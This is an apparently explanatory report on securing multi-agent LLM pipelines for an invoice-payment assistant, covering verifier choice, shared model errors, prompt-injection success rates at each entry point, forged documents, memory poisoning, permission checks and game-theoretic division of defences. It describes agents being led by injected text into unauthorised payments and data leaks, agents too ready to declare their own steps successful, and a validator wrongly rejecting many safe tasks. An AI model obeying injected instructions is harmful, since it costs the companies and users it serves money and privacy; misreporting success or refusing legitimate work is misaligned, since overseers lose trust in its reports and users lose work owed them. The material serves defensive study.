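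GPT-5.4 was the better planner. Without a verifier, its plans led to 80.4% accuracy with this executor, compared with 69.9% for GLM-5.1's plans. But the best pairing used GPT-5.4 to check GLM-5.1's plans, which added 13.9 points. When the models swapped roles, GLM-5.1's checks lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Having GPT-5.4 check its own plans did not improve accuracy. The best pairing also cost slightly less than GPT-5.4 planning without a verifier ($0.042 per task), because checking a short plan costs less than writing one.

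Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth its cost only if it could plan better than the planner. The largest gain and the largest loss in the pilot fit this rule, but some other results don't. GLM-5.1 can't plan better than itself, yet checking its own plans added 4.6 points. Adding a verifier raised the all-MiniMax team's score by 3.9 points but lowered the all-GLM and all-GPT teams' scores by 0.8 and 2.0. These differences could be chance, since the researchers give each two-stage score a margin of error of two to three points. The best team's 3.4-point lead over GPT-5.4 planning without a verifier could also be chance.

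A second result is weaker support than it seems. On FinanceBench, adding Qwen3.5-27B as verifier between a MiniMax-M2.7 planner and a GLM-5.1 executor raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%, which Jiang and colleagues describe as the same pattern. But they report no run with Qwen3.5-27B as the planner for that executor. In the FinanceBench runs where it was the planner, it did worse than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The gain was also only 14 questions out of 150.

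The loss from GLM-5.1's checks is surprisingly large. Under the one-retry formula, a verifier would have to reject at least about a third of the good plans to lower an 80.4% success rate by 5.1 points, even if it never helped correct a bad one. Such frequent false rejections seem unlikely, because the verifier had instructions to approve plans by default. The loss may also have occurred because GPT-5.4 followed mistaken objections and made good plans worse. The formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a retry after a false rejection is as likely to succeed as a first attempt.

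The pilot also can't separate the effect of planning skill from the effect of using a different company's model, because the verifier that helped most was both a better planner and from a different company. Using a different company's model is not enough by itself, since GLM-5.1 did harm as a verifier for GPT-5.4. A useful comparison would have been a better planner checking a weaker one from the same company. Until someone runs more such tests, the rule is a sensible way to shortlist verifiers, since a company that has compared planners already has the necessary results. The evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a verifier without testing it.

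### How often models share mistakes

A verifier is likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors, even across companies.

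When the same study used some models to grade others, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions that it would have got wrong. A similar effect could explain why GLM-5.1's checks made GPT-5.4's plans worse.

More recent models also share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 when they came from the same company and 0.46 when they came from different companies. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. The correlation was higher in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568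 questions. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Buying several verifiers is therefore less useful than it sounds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. To measure how much independent information a panel of k judges provides, Kohli used the formula

effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

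where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The best single judge matched the panel there (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on the other two datasets, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The correct answers were the majority views of 100 people, often on ambiguous sentences, so some of the shared errors may be a shared difference from human readers. Even so, a company with a fixed budget for checking should usually try one good verifier before it pays for a panel.

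### Choosing a verifier from another family

A model family is a set of related models, usually from one company. Many designers choose a verifier from a different family in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

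p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Lowering the correlation reduces only the second term, while a more accurate model usually reduces both.

The formula can also describe an invoice verifier that calculates each payment itself and rejects any that differs from its result. Here p₁ is the pipeline's error rate, 0.154, and p₂ is the verifier's error rate. For simplicity, suppose that whenever both are wrong, they calculate the same wrong payment. The table uses an invented error rate for each verifier and the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families. Retries after real errors again succeed 40% of the time.

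| Verifier | Own error rate | Correlation | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.054 | 0.879 |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.067 | 0.882 |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.017 | 0.891 |

The verifier from another model family catches more errors but also rejects more correct payments. Halving the verifier's error rate improves both error detection and the acceptance of correct payments, and it raises the success rate about four times as much as switching families does.

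Measurements support this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type, the rates were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company learns far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing whether the two models are related.

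*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) was more favourable to mixing model families. It tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. For the invoice verifier with d at 0.6 and f at 0.05, this is 0.929 − 0.846, or 8.3 percentage points. Unlimited retries could add at most that much if every attempt were independent. Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked those of a model from another family. Verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembled their own.

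Gorbett and colleagues had models judge short fixed claims, while Lu and colleagues had them read another model's full solution, where familiar reasoning may make a wrong answer more convincing. The second task is closer to what a plan verifier does. But a strong model's family is often strong too, so the solutions it checks from other families may contain more errors, and more obvious ones. Part of the apparent benefit of mixing families may therefore come from checking weaker models. It is reasonable to choose a verifier from a different family than the planner when it is as accurate as the alternative, but not when it is clearly less accurate.

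### When checking is easier than producing

A verifier can be useful even if it couldn't have produced the answer, as long as the answer is easy to check. Solving a large Sudoku takes much longer than checking that no number repeats in a row, column or box. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, verification helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Some plans may also contain faults that are easy to see once the plan is written, which is another reason for caution about requiring the verifier to be a better planner.

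A stronger model's errors are harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check each other's work on 12 benchmarks. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger models' wrong solutions tended to be internally consistent, with fewer contradictions and other visible slips than the weaker models'.

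The company should therefore measure its verifier again after upgrading the planner. With the better planner, R is 0.903. If d stayed at 0.6, the verifier in the first example would add 1.9 points instead of 3.0. If d fell to 0.3 because the remaining errors were subtler, the verifier would add only 0.7 points.

A stronger verifier doesn't always help much. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank when strong models wrote the solutions, and also on the easiest and hardest problems. Both verifiers recognised most correct answers on easy problems, and neither helped much on hard ones. Verifiers often worked out their own answer for comparison, and in 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems, that answer was wrong. A strong verifier was most useful when a weak or middling model answered problems of medium difficulty.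 The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and problems of medium difficulty for current models are harder.

Giving the verifier better information can help without a stronger model. *VeriHarness* (2026), a verification system for long tasks, gives several reasons a model can improve on its own output. The verifier can concentrate on one claim, look up a source the first attempt missed, compare several attempts that disagree, and use a checklist based on past failures. In the invoice assistant, a verifier that sees only the reader's record can't notice that the reader left out the word "reminder", however capable its model is. A verifier that sees the original invoice could notice the omission, though a fraudster's hidden text could then reach it too. One that sees the payment history could find that the company has already paid.

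Approvals need more scrutiny than rejections. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) studied cyberattack agents in which the same model acted and then judged whether each step had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the explanations for these judgements from 0 to 1. The explanations generally fitted the evidence, but they scored 0.70 for caution when the verdict was success and 0.92 when it was failure. This suggests that the agents were too ready to declare success. It doesn't show how often they were wrong, because no person had labelled the correct verdicts.

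For the invoice assistant, the company should first test a stronger planner against a stronger verifier on the same invoices, including the cost of retries. The verifier should get the stronger model if that model reliably finds the current planner's errors, the planner can correct them, and the success rate rises more per dollar than it would with a stronger planner. The test should record d, f and s separately. At the pipeline's current reliability, it would make about 154 errors on 1,000 invoices with known answers, enough to estimate a detection rate of 0.6 to within about eight percentage points. If d is high but s is low, the company should spend the money on improving second attempts instead of on a stronger verifier.

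## Measuring where an attack does the most damage

To decide where to add robustness, the company needs to estimate how often attackers could mislead each stage and how much money it would then lose.

### Estimating the loss at each entry point

An entry point is a place where someone can put text that a stage will read. The expected monthly loss through an entry point is

n × c × h × L

As before, n is the number of attempts per month and L is the loss from each success. The other two factors split the pipeline's attack success rate into c, the share of attempts that compromise a stage (make it do what the attacker wants), and h, the share of those compromises that end in harm.

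To find the entry points, the company lists everything that each stage reads and everyone who can change it. Anyone can email an invoice to the reader. The planner also consults the supplier records, which suppliers can edit through a website, and follows a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every task. Only a few employees and the software vendor can edit the system prompt. With invented figures, the estimates might be:

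| Entry point | Who can write there | n | c | h | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed invoice | Anyone | 10 | 5% | 100% | $44,000 |
| Supplier record | Suppliers, and anyone with a stolen supplier password | 1 | 30% | 50% | $13,200 |
| Planner's system prompt | A few employees and the vendor | 0.01 | 85% | 100% | $748 |

The loss per success is $88,000 throughout. The system prompt is the easiest entry point to exploit for someone who has access, but it has the lowest expected loss because attempts happen only about once every eight years. That estimate assumes each success redirects one payment. If an altered prompt redirected 50 payments before anyone noticed, the expected loss would be $37,400 a month, not far below the loss from emailed invoices.

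The company can measure c and h by testing. It has to guess n from industry reports and its own records, which include only the attacks that someone noticed.

### Testing one entry point at a time

The company can attack a copy of the pipeline that makes payments from a simulated bank account. It should test each entry point separately, because an attack's location alone can change the result. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) found that an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed identical injected instructions 2.6 times as often in one kind of file as in another.

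An attack's success also depends on how it enters the system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested attacks on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Attacks through tool output succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for messages between agents, 28% for attacks on how the orchestrator (the coordinating agent) directed the others, and 19% for user input. The models dated from 2024, and the paper reports only the highest rate among three models for each attack, so no single model was necessarily this vulnerable. An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its role, whether or not the final result changed.

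The company should measure harm at the end of the pipeline, because the effect of a compromise can weaken at later stages. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) planted malicious entries in agents' memories. On average, the agents stored the entries 98% of the time, but the entries later took effect 60% of the time, so a test that measured only storage would have overstated the danger.

The company should also count actual payments instead of asking a model whether an attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and judge whether the attack had succeeded. They also ran programs that looked for effects of the attack, such as altered credentials. For GPT-5.4, the judging model classified 12.6% of attacks as successful, while the programs found effects in 19.6% of runs.

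Attacks from outside provide little data on what happens after a compromise. If c is 5%, then 200 fraudulent invoices will compromise the reader about ten times, which is too few for a good estimate of h. The company can measure h directly by writing false records and giving them to the planner, as if the reader had failed. Every run then shows whether the later stages stop the payment.

These runs should also record which stage noticed something wrong. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) developed a set of labels for this in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*. They describe two systems that completed the same harmful task. In one, the planner recognised the harm, but the agent below it saw only its own step and carried on. In the other, the planner missed the harm and an agent refused, so the planner gave the task to a different agent, which completed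 it. The attack success rate would be the same for both systems, but they need different repairs. A more capable planner might help the second system, but the first system's planner already recognised the harm, so that system needs a way to make the planner's warnings binding.

A low attack success rate means little if a company tested only attacks that work on weak models. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their competition and reran them on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had worked against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus.

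A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that an entry point is safe either. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company would need around 300 attempts without a success to conclude that the rate is below 1%.

### Ordinary performance in PEAR

*PEAR*, by Dong and colleagues, measures how well planner-executor systems perform ordinary tasks and how often attacks on the same systems succeed. The benchmark has 84 user tasks: 14 in banking, 17 on the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel and 33 with calendars and email. It also has 120 attack tasks, made up of 40 harmful actions such as unauthorised payments, 40 leaks of private information and 40 attempts to exhaust the system's time or computing resources. To test attacks during normal work, the researchers paired each user task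 with ten harmful actions and ten leaks, which gave 1,680 combinations. Programs checked whether the user's task and the attack had succeeded.

They ran the user tasks with 23 pairs of models from four families. The pairs included every combination of a weak and a stronger model in two cases:

| Weak and stronger model | Both weak | Stronger planner only | Stronger executor only | Both stronger |
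|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% |

Starting from two GPT-5-mini models, switching to a weak planner lowered the score by 21.5 percentage points, while switching to a weak executor did not lower it. Starting from two Gemini 2.5 Flash models, a weak planner lowered the score by 30.6 points and a weak executor by 23.5. The Shapley values calculated from these scores are +17.8 points for upgrading the planner and −5.3 for upgrading the executor with the GPT models, and +20.9 and +13.9 with the Gemini models.

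The GPT results clearly support Dong and colleagues' finding that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. The Gemini results are less certain, because the two mixed teams were only seven points apart, with stated errors of 3.0 and 4.5 points. The Claude and DeepSeek pairs add little, because every model tested in those families was fairly strong and the scores within each family differed by less than eight points. The planner in *PEAR* can also look at the results and revise its plan, which favoured the planner in other performance studies.

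Memory mattered mainly for the planner. Giving it a record of earlier steps raised performance by 11 to 34 points. Also giving the executor memory made little difference, except with two Gemini pairs, where it added about ten points. The company would therefore lose a lot of performance if it removed the planner's memory to close that entry point.

### Attack success by entry point in PEAR

The injection tests used one pair of models from each of two families. GPT-5-mini planned and GPT-5-nano executed in the GPT pair, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did both jobs in the Gemini pair. The researchers attacked the planner's initial input (the planner's start), the planner's message to the executor (the executor's start), the executor's report back to the planner (the executor's end) and each agent's system prompt. For harmful actions, the attack success rates were:

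| Entry point | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's start | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Executor's start | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| Executor's end | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Planner's system prompt | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Executor's system prompt | 70.9% | 85.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner are the most damaging, probably because a misled planner distorts every later step. The GPT rates fit this explanation well. Even the relatively high rate at the executor's end fits, because the planner reads the executor's report next.

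However, the GPT comparison mixes the effect of the stage with the effect of the model, because GPT-5-mini might have been easier to mislead than GPT-5-nano in any position. The Gemini pair avoids this problem, and there the planner's start was only 3.2 points more vulnerable than the executor's. Altering the planner's system prompt was no more effective than altering the executor's, except for leaks of private information, where altering Gemini's planner prompt succeeded 76.8% of the time and altering its executor prompt 63.2%. The planner was usually the more damaging target, but the size of the difference varied with the model and the attacker's goal.

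These rates also assume that the attacker already has access. Few outsiders can edit a system prompt or the messages between two agents, so a rate of 85% there may matter less than a rate of 5% on emailed invoices. Outsiders can reach the planner's start and the executor's end indirectly, through documents and tool results. The company should test those routes with attacks that begin outside the pipeline, because the reader or a tool may change the attack's text on the way.

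### Are better performers easier to attack?

Dong and colleagues also report that, within a model family, the teams that did better on user tasks were easier to attack. If so, every purchase of a more capable model would create a security problem. The claim rests on three teams from each of two families:

| Planner and executor | User tasks completed | Harmful actions | Privacy leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
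| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 69.4% | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 71.8% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 72.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro | 64.2% | 87.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 69.0% | 93.0% | 80.5% |

The GPT teams' performance differed by less than three points, and each score had an error of two to four points, so their order could easily be due to chance. Among the Gemini teams, the pattern depends on a single team that came first in all three columns. The researchers didn't attack the teams with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which completed only 30% to 49% of the user tasks. Including those teams would have made the comparison more useful.

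The attack tasks in this comparison also came directly from the user, so they measured whether a system would obey a malicious user. The invoice company needs to know whether an outsider can make the system act against an honest user.

Other studies disagree about whether more capable models are more vulnerable. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models that produced better travel plans, articles and code were also more likely to carry out harmful actions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from four models. But Dziemian and colleagues, with 13 models, found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (r = −0.31), which could be due to chance. The more capable Claude models were harder to attack, and a model's family predicted its robustness better than its capability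 did. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation (r = −0.28), but their plot left out GPT-5, a very capable model that attacks often succeeded against.

The type of attack may explain some of the disagreement. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested 18 models against a forged document and against another agent's unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always accepted the forged document and never accepted the unsupported claim. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accepted the document 8% of the time and the claim 51%. Across all 18 models, vulnerability to one attack was negatively correlated with vulnerability to the other (rank correlation −0.76). A company therefore can't use one robustness score for every stage, because the model that reads documents has to withstand false ones, while the planner mostly receives claims from another model.

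### A strong planner behind a weak reader

Wang and Mannby tested whether a robust planner would catch what a cheap reader missed, using two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents answered 180 questions about a collection of files in which the researchers had planted forged records. The orchestrator either read the files itself or had to rely on a sub-agent's report. The stronger and weaker models were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. The table gives the share of questions on which the forgery produced a wrong answer.

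| System | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads, no orchestrator | Strong orchestrator, weaker reader | Strong orchestrator, equally strong reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, forgery A | 0.6% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Claude Code, forgery B | 0.6% | 75.6% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Codex, forgery A | 0% | 32.2% | 24.4% | 0.6% |

Splitting the work did no harm when both models were strong, so the weaker reader caused the harm. The paper's title still overstates the result. With forgery B in Claude Code, the system's failure rate was about halfway between the two models' rates, so the orchestrator corrected or avoided many errors. Wang and Mannby also designed their forgeries so that only a careful reader would detect them. On another forgery, Codex's strong model failed on 172 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, so using it as the reader would have given little protection.

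A strong model can't correct an error if it doesn't receive the evidence. In a simulated chain, five strong models received a report from an agent that an attacker had misled, and they repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 cases.

For the invoice company, this is a reason to give the reader a robust model even if reading is its easiest job. But the company should try cheaper changes first. In a small follow-up test, the system failed on 15 of 40 questions with no defence. Adding a verifier that was told only that the files might be unreliable reduced the failures to 1, and telling the orchestrator to read the record itself reduced them to none.

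### Does the model or the architecture decide the outcome?

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, argue that an attack's success depends on the pipeline's architecture and hardly at all on the model. They built a pipeline with ten agents in five layers: an orchestrator, a planner, four that did the work, two that reviewed it, and two that wrote and checked the final answer. They tested it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, in 1,080 runs with attacks and 90 without.

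| What the attacker controlled | Attack success rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| Material that the pipeline retrieved | 61–72% |
| Results or reviews from individual agents | 79–83% |
| Signals that the plan was complete | 81–86% |
| A substitute for a genuine agent | 76–78% |

The paper calls the attack through retrieved material the most effective. This attack had the lowest success rates, but it reduced the accuracy of the final answers, normally 80%, more than any other. The two reviewers and the final checker gave little protection. The pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks, and from fewer than 10% of those that came through retrieved material or false completion signals.

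Bappy and colleagues base their conclusion on the success rates, which differed more between attacks than between models. They put the largest difference between models at 7 points, though their range for retrieved material spans 11. More importantly, they never changed the architecture, so the differences between attacks don't show how a different pipeline would respond. Each attack also had its own definition of success. Their supporting formula for attack success has no term for the model, but it depends on the messages that agents send each other, which the model writes.

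Experiments that change only one of the two show that both matter. Wang and Mannby used the same software and orchestrator (Claude Opus 4.6) throughout and changed only the reader. The failure rate was 82% with GPT-OSS-20B as the reader, 54% with GPT-4o-mini, and 2% with a second instance of Opus 4.6.

Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test software and repeated them with the same models inside Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 of 456 worked again, but part of that drop would have happened even in the original software, because an attack that succeeds once often fails on a second try. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* tested the same four models in two agent designs. On average, attacks succeeded 79% of the time against agents that planned in advance and 91% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went.

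The company therefore has to test the candidate models inside its own pipeline. It can't rely on a model's published attack success rate, or assume that a well-designed pipeline makes the choice of model unimportant.

### Limiting what a compromised stage can do

A more robust model reduces c, the chance that an attack compromises a stage. Permissions reduce h, the chance that the compromise leads to harm. Permissions work best when ordinary software outside the models enforces them, because injected text can't change that software's decisions.

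*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which permissions can apply. They can limit which tools a stage sees, whether the current step may use a tool, what details the stage may give the tool, how much data comes back, and how much authority one agent can pass to another. For the invoice assistant, the details matter most. The executor has to be able to make payments, and permission to use the payment tool allows fraudulent payments as well as honest ones, but a rule about the recipient and amount can distinguish them.

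This may be why broad limits helped only partly in the experiment by Paul and Nandy. Restricting each agent to the tools for its role prevented every observed attempt to use another role's tools. But attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%, and attacks on the orchestrator succeeded 16% of the time, down from 28%. Attacks through user input and messages between agents succeeded as often as before.

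In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested how well permissions contain a stage that has already failed. Their pipeline had a supervisor, a researcher, a validator (their name for the verifier) and an executor that could change a database of emails. They gave it 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones. They replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything, which set c to 100%.

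The executor carried out every unsafe action when there was no authorisation check outside the models. Adding this check blocked all of them, although the validator still approved every one. All the safe tasks still went through.

The authorisation had two parts. One was a signed, single-use token showing that the validator had approved that particular task. The other was a policy check, which compared the action and the data it would affect with a list of what the pipeline may do. The researchers tested each part alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The token stopped nothing, because the attacker could sign false approvals. The policy check stopped every unsafe action, because it checked whether the action was allowed, even if the approval had a valid signature.

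The fall from 100% to 0% shows that the software enforced its policy whatever the validator did, but not that a company could write an equally accurate policy for its own work. In the main test, the policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results, so it was bound to block every unsafe task. No unsafe action got through when they repeated the test with a handwritten list that didn't use the labels, but the same group wrote the list and the tasks, and the two agreed in all 60 cases. The experiment also covered only 13 types of action and one model, Gemma 4 31B, and the comparison of the two parts was a single run of the 60 tasks.

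Permissions also can't fix a stage that rejects too many safe tasks. In a second attack, Safin and colleagues put a false approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. The validator detected it, and no unsafe action went through, even without the authorisation. But the validator also rejected 59% of the safe tasks without the authorisation and 49% with it, a difference probably due to chance. When another model removed the false approvals before they reached the validator, the share of safe tasks rejected fell from 49% to 7%. The validator then approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, but the policy check blocked them. This attack was unusually conspicuous, so the filter might miss subtler ones. The result still shows that the company should count delays to legitimate payments as part of an attack's damage.

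### Comparing permissions with a more robust model

Halving the reader's attack success rate would save the company $22,000 a month, as before. A list of approved accounts that blocked 95% of the fraudulent payments from emailed invoices would save $41,800 a month. With the list in place, the more robust reader would save only another $1,100.

If a fraudster can use the website to add an account to the list, the list does not reduce the $13,200 that the company expects to lose through the supplier records. If a telephone call before each change of account would stop 80% of those attacks, it would save another $10,560.

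These savings take staff time and delay some payments to suppliers. If 20 honest suppliers change accounts each month and each call takes 15 minutes, staff need five hours a month for the calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring such burdens, delays and wrongly refused actions as well as the attacks that a permission prevents. If staff routinely override the list because it blocks too many honest payments, it won't keep its 95% success rate.

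The company should therefore start with permissions wherever it can write a precise rule for legitimate actions, then run the attack tests again. A more robust model is most valuable where no such rule exists. For example, a fraudster who has gained control of a real supplier's approved account might send an invoice that names that account, and the reader might copy the inflated amount. Neither the list nor the telephone call would stop that payment, but a reader that resisted the attack might, as might a verifier that compared the amount with the original order.

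## Dividing protection when the attacker can see it

The loss estimates for the invoice assistant assumed a fixed number of attempts at each entry point, but that number depends on where the company puts its protection. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, explain that an analyst who adds a defence to a risk model and leaves the threat unchanged will usually overestimate what the defence achieves. For example, if every US post office had installed equipment to sterilise anthrax and the public had known, an attacker might have used a private courier instead.

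They make the same criticism of the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", which the US Department of Homeland Security has used for chemical facilities. The invoice assistant's formula, n × c × h × L, is a version of it in which n is the threat. Acting on an estimate of the threat can make the estimate wrong. If the company decides that fraudsters will mostly attack the reader and protects it heavily, the fraudsters will attack something else. Multiplying average values can also underestimate the risk, because attackers prefer targets that are both vulnerable and valuable.

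The company should minimise its average loss if attacks hit the stages at random, but its largest loss if an attacker sees the protection and picks the stage where an attack costs the company most. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) calls it a common but conservative assumption that the attacker sees everything, since a real attacker may not know which targets are worth most. The assumption is partly realistic for the invoice assistant, because a fraudster can send test invoices and see which ones the company pays.

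### The Stackelberg security game

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described markets in 1934 in which one firm moves first and another responds. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a way of dividing limited protection among several targets. The attacker observes the division and attacks one target. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, give each target four payoffs:

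- Aᵤ, the attacker's payoff if the target is unprotected
- Aₚ, the attacker's payoff if the target is protected, which is no higher than Aᵤ
- Dᵤ, the defender's payoff if the target is unprotected
- Dₚ, the defender's payoff if the target is protected, which is no lower than Dᵤ

If the defender protects a target with probability q, an attack there gives the attacker an average of qAₚ + (1 − q)Aᵤ and the defender an average of qDₚ + (1 − q)Dᵤ. The attacker chooses the target with the highest average payoff. The defender can predict this choice, so it sets the probabilities so that the attacker's best choice does as little damage as possible.

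The game is simplest when the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The attacker then always prefers the target where the defender would lose most, so the defender's best strategy is to minimise the largest loss.

### Why protected stages end up equally attractive

An airport patrol is either at a terminal or not, but a company can harden a stage by degrees. Suppose that an attack on stage i costs the company an average of Lᵢ when the stage has no extra protection, and that spending xᵢ on protection reduces this to Lᵢ × exp(−aᵢxᵢ). A higher aᵢ means that protection works faster at that stage. With a budget B, the company wants to

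minimise the largest Lᵢ × exp(−aᵢxᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ B and xᵢ ≥ 0

In the best division, every protected stage has the same loss, v. If a protected stage had a lower loss than the worst stage, the company could reduce the largest loss by moving a little of that stage's money to the worst stage, or by sharing it among the worst stages if several are tied. A stage whose loss is below v without any protection gets nothing, because the attacker already has better targets.

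Reducing a stage's loss from Lᵢ to v costs ln(Lᵢ/v)/aᵢ. The company can find v by lowering it until the total cost for all stages with Lᵢ above v equals the budget.

In *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, Azim and Abdallah (2024) prove the rule for two sites. There is exactly one best division, and it either makes the two expected losses equal or gives the whole budget to one site. Their proof assumes only that more protection always makes an attack less likely to succeed, so the rule doesn't depend on the exponential formula.

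### Two weeks of work on three stages

In this example, which uses invented figures, a successful fraudster would cost the company $100,000 by attacking the planner, $60,000 by attacking the executor and $40,000 by attacking the reader. An engineer has two weeks to harden the pipeline. A week's work would cut the loss by 39% at the planner (a = 0.5), 63% at the executor (a = 1) and 86% at the reader (a = 2). The table compares several ways to divide the two weeks, with losses in thousands of dollars.

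| Division | Weeks on planner | Weeks on executor | Weeks on reader | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Equal shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 37.7 | 71.7 |
| In proportion to the unprotected losses | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 37.2 | 60.7 |
| Best against random failures | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 37.1 | 63.6 |
| Everything on the planner | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 45.6 | 60.0 |
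| Best against an observing attacker | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 42.2 | 43.3 |

The random failures in the table are equally likely at every stage. They could be accidents, or attacks by someone who sends the same message to thousands of companies without studying any of them. To minimise the average loss, the engineer should spend each hour where it prevents the most damage, until another hour would prevent the same damage at every stage. This happens when aᵢLᵢ × exp(−aᵢxᵢ) is equal for all three. The reader gets almost half a week because work there is so effective.

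Against an observing attacker, the engineer should protect only the planner until its loss falls to the executor's $60,000, which takes 1.02 weeks. The engineer should then divide the remaining time so that the two losses fall together, with two-thirds going to the planner because protection works half as fast there as at the executor. After two weeks, both losses are $43,300. An attack on the unprotected reader causes a loss of only $40,000, so time spent there would have been wasted. With more than 2.24 weeks available, the engineer should protect the reader too.

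Protection works faster on the reader than on the planner, which is a reason to spend time on the reader when failures are random. Against an attacker, the planner gets most of the time even though protection works slowest there, because its loss has to come down.

The second half of the rule leaves unattractive stages unprotected. *Vulnerability and Defence* (Iqbal, Honhaga and colleagues, 2025) analyses a defender who protects four tanks from drones, and derives equations that make the attacker indifferent between all four. In the invoice example, making all three stages equally attractive would require a loss of $42,800 at each. The reader stage would then need negative protection, which is impossible, so the company should drop it from the equations and solve them again for the other two stages.

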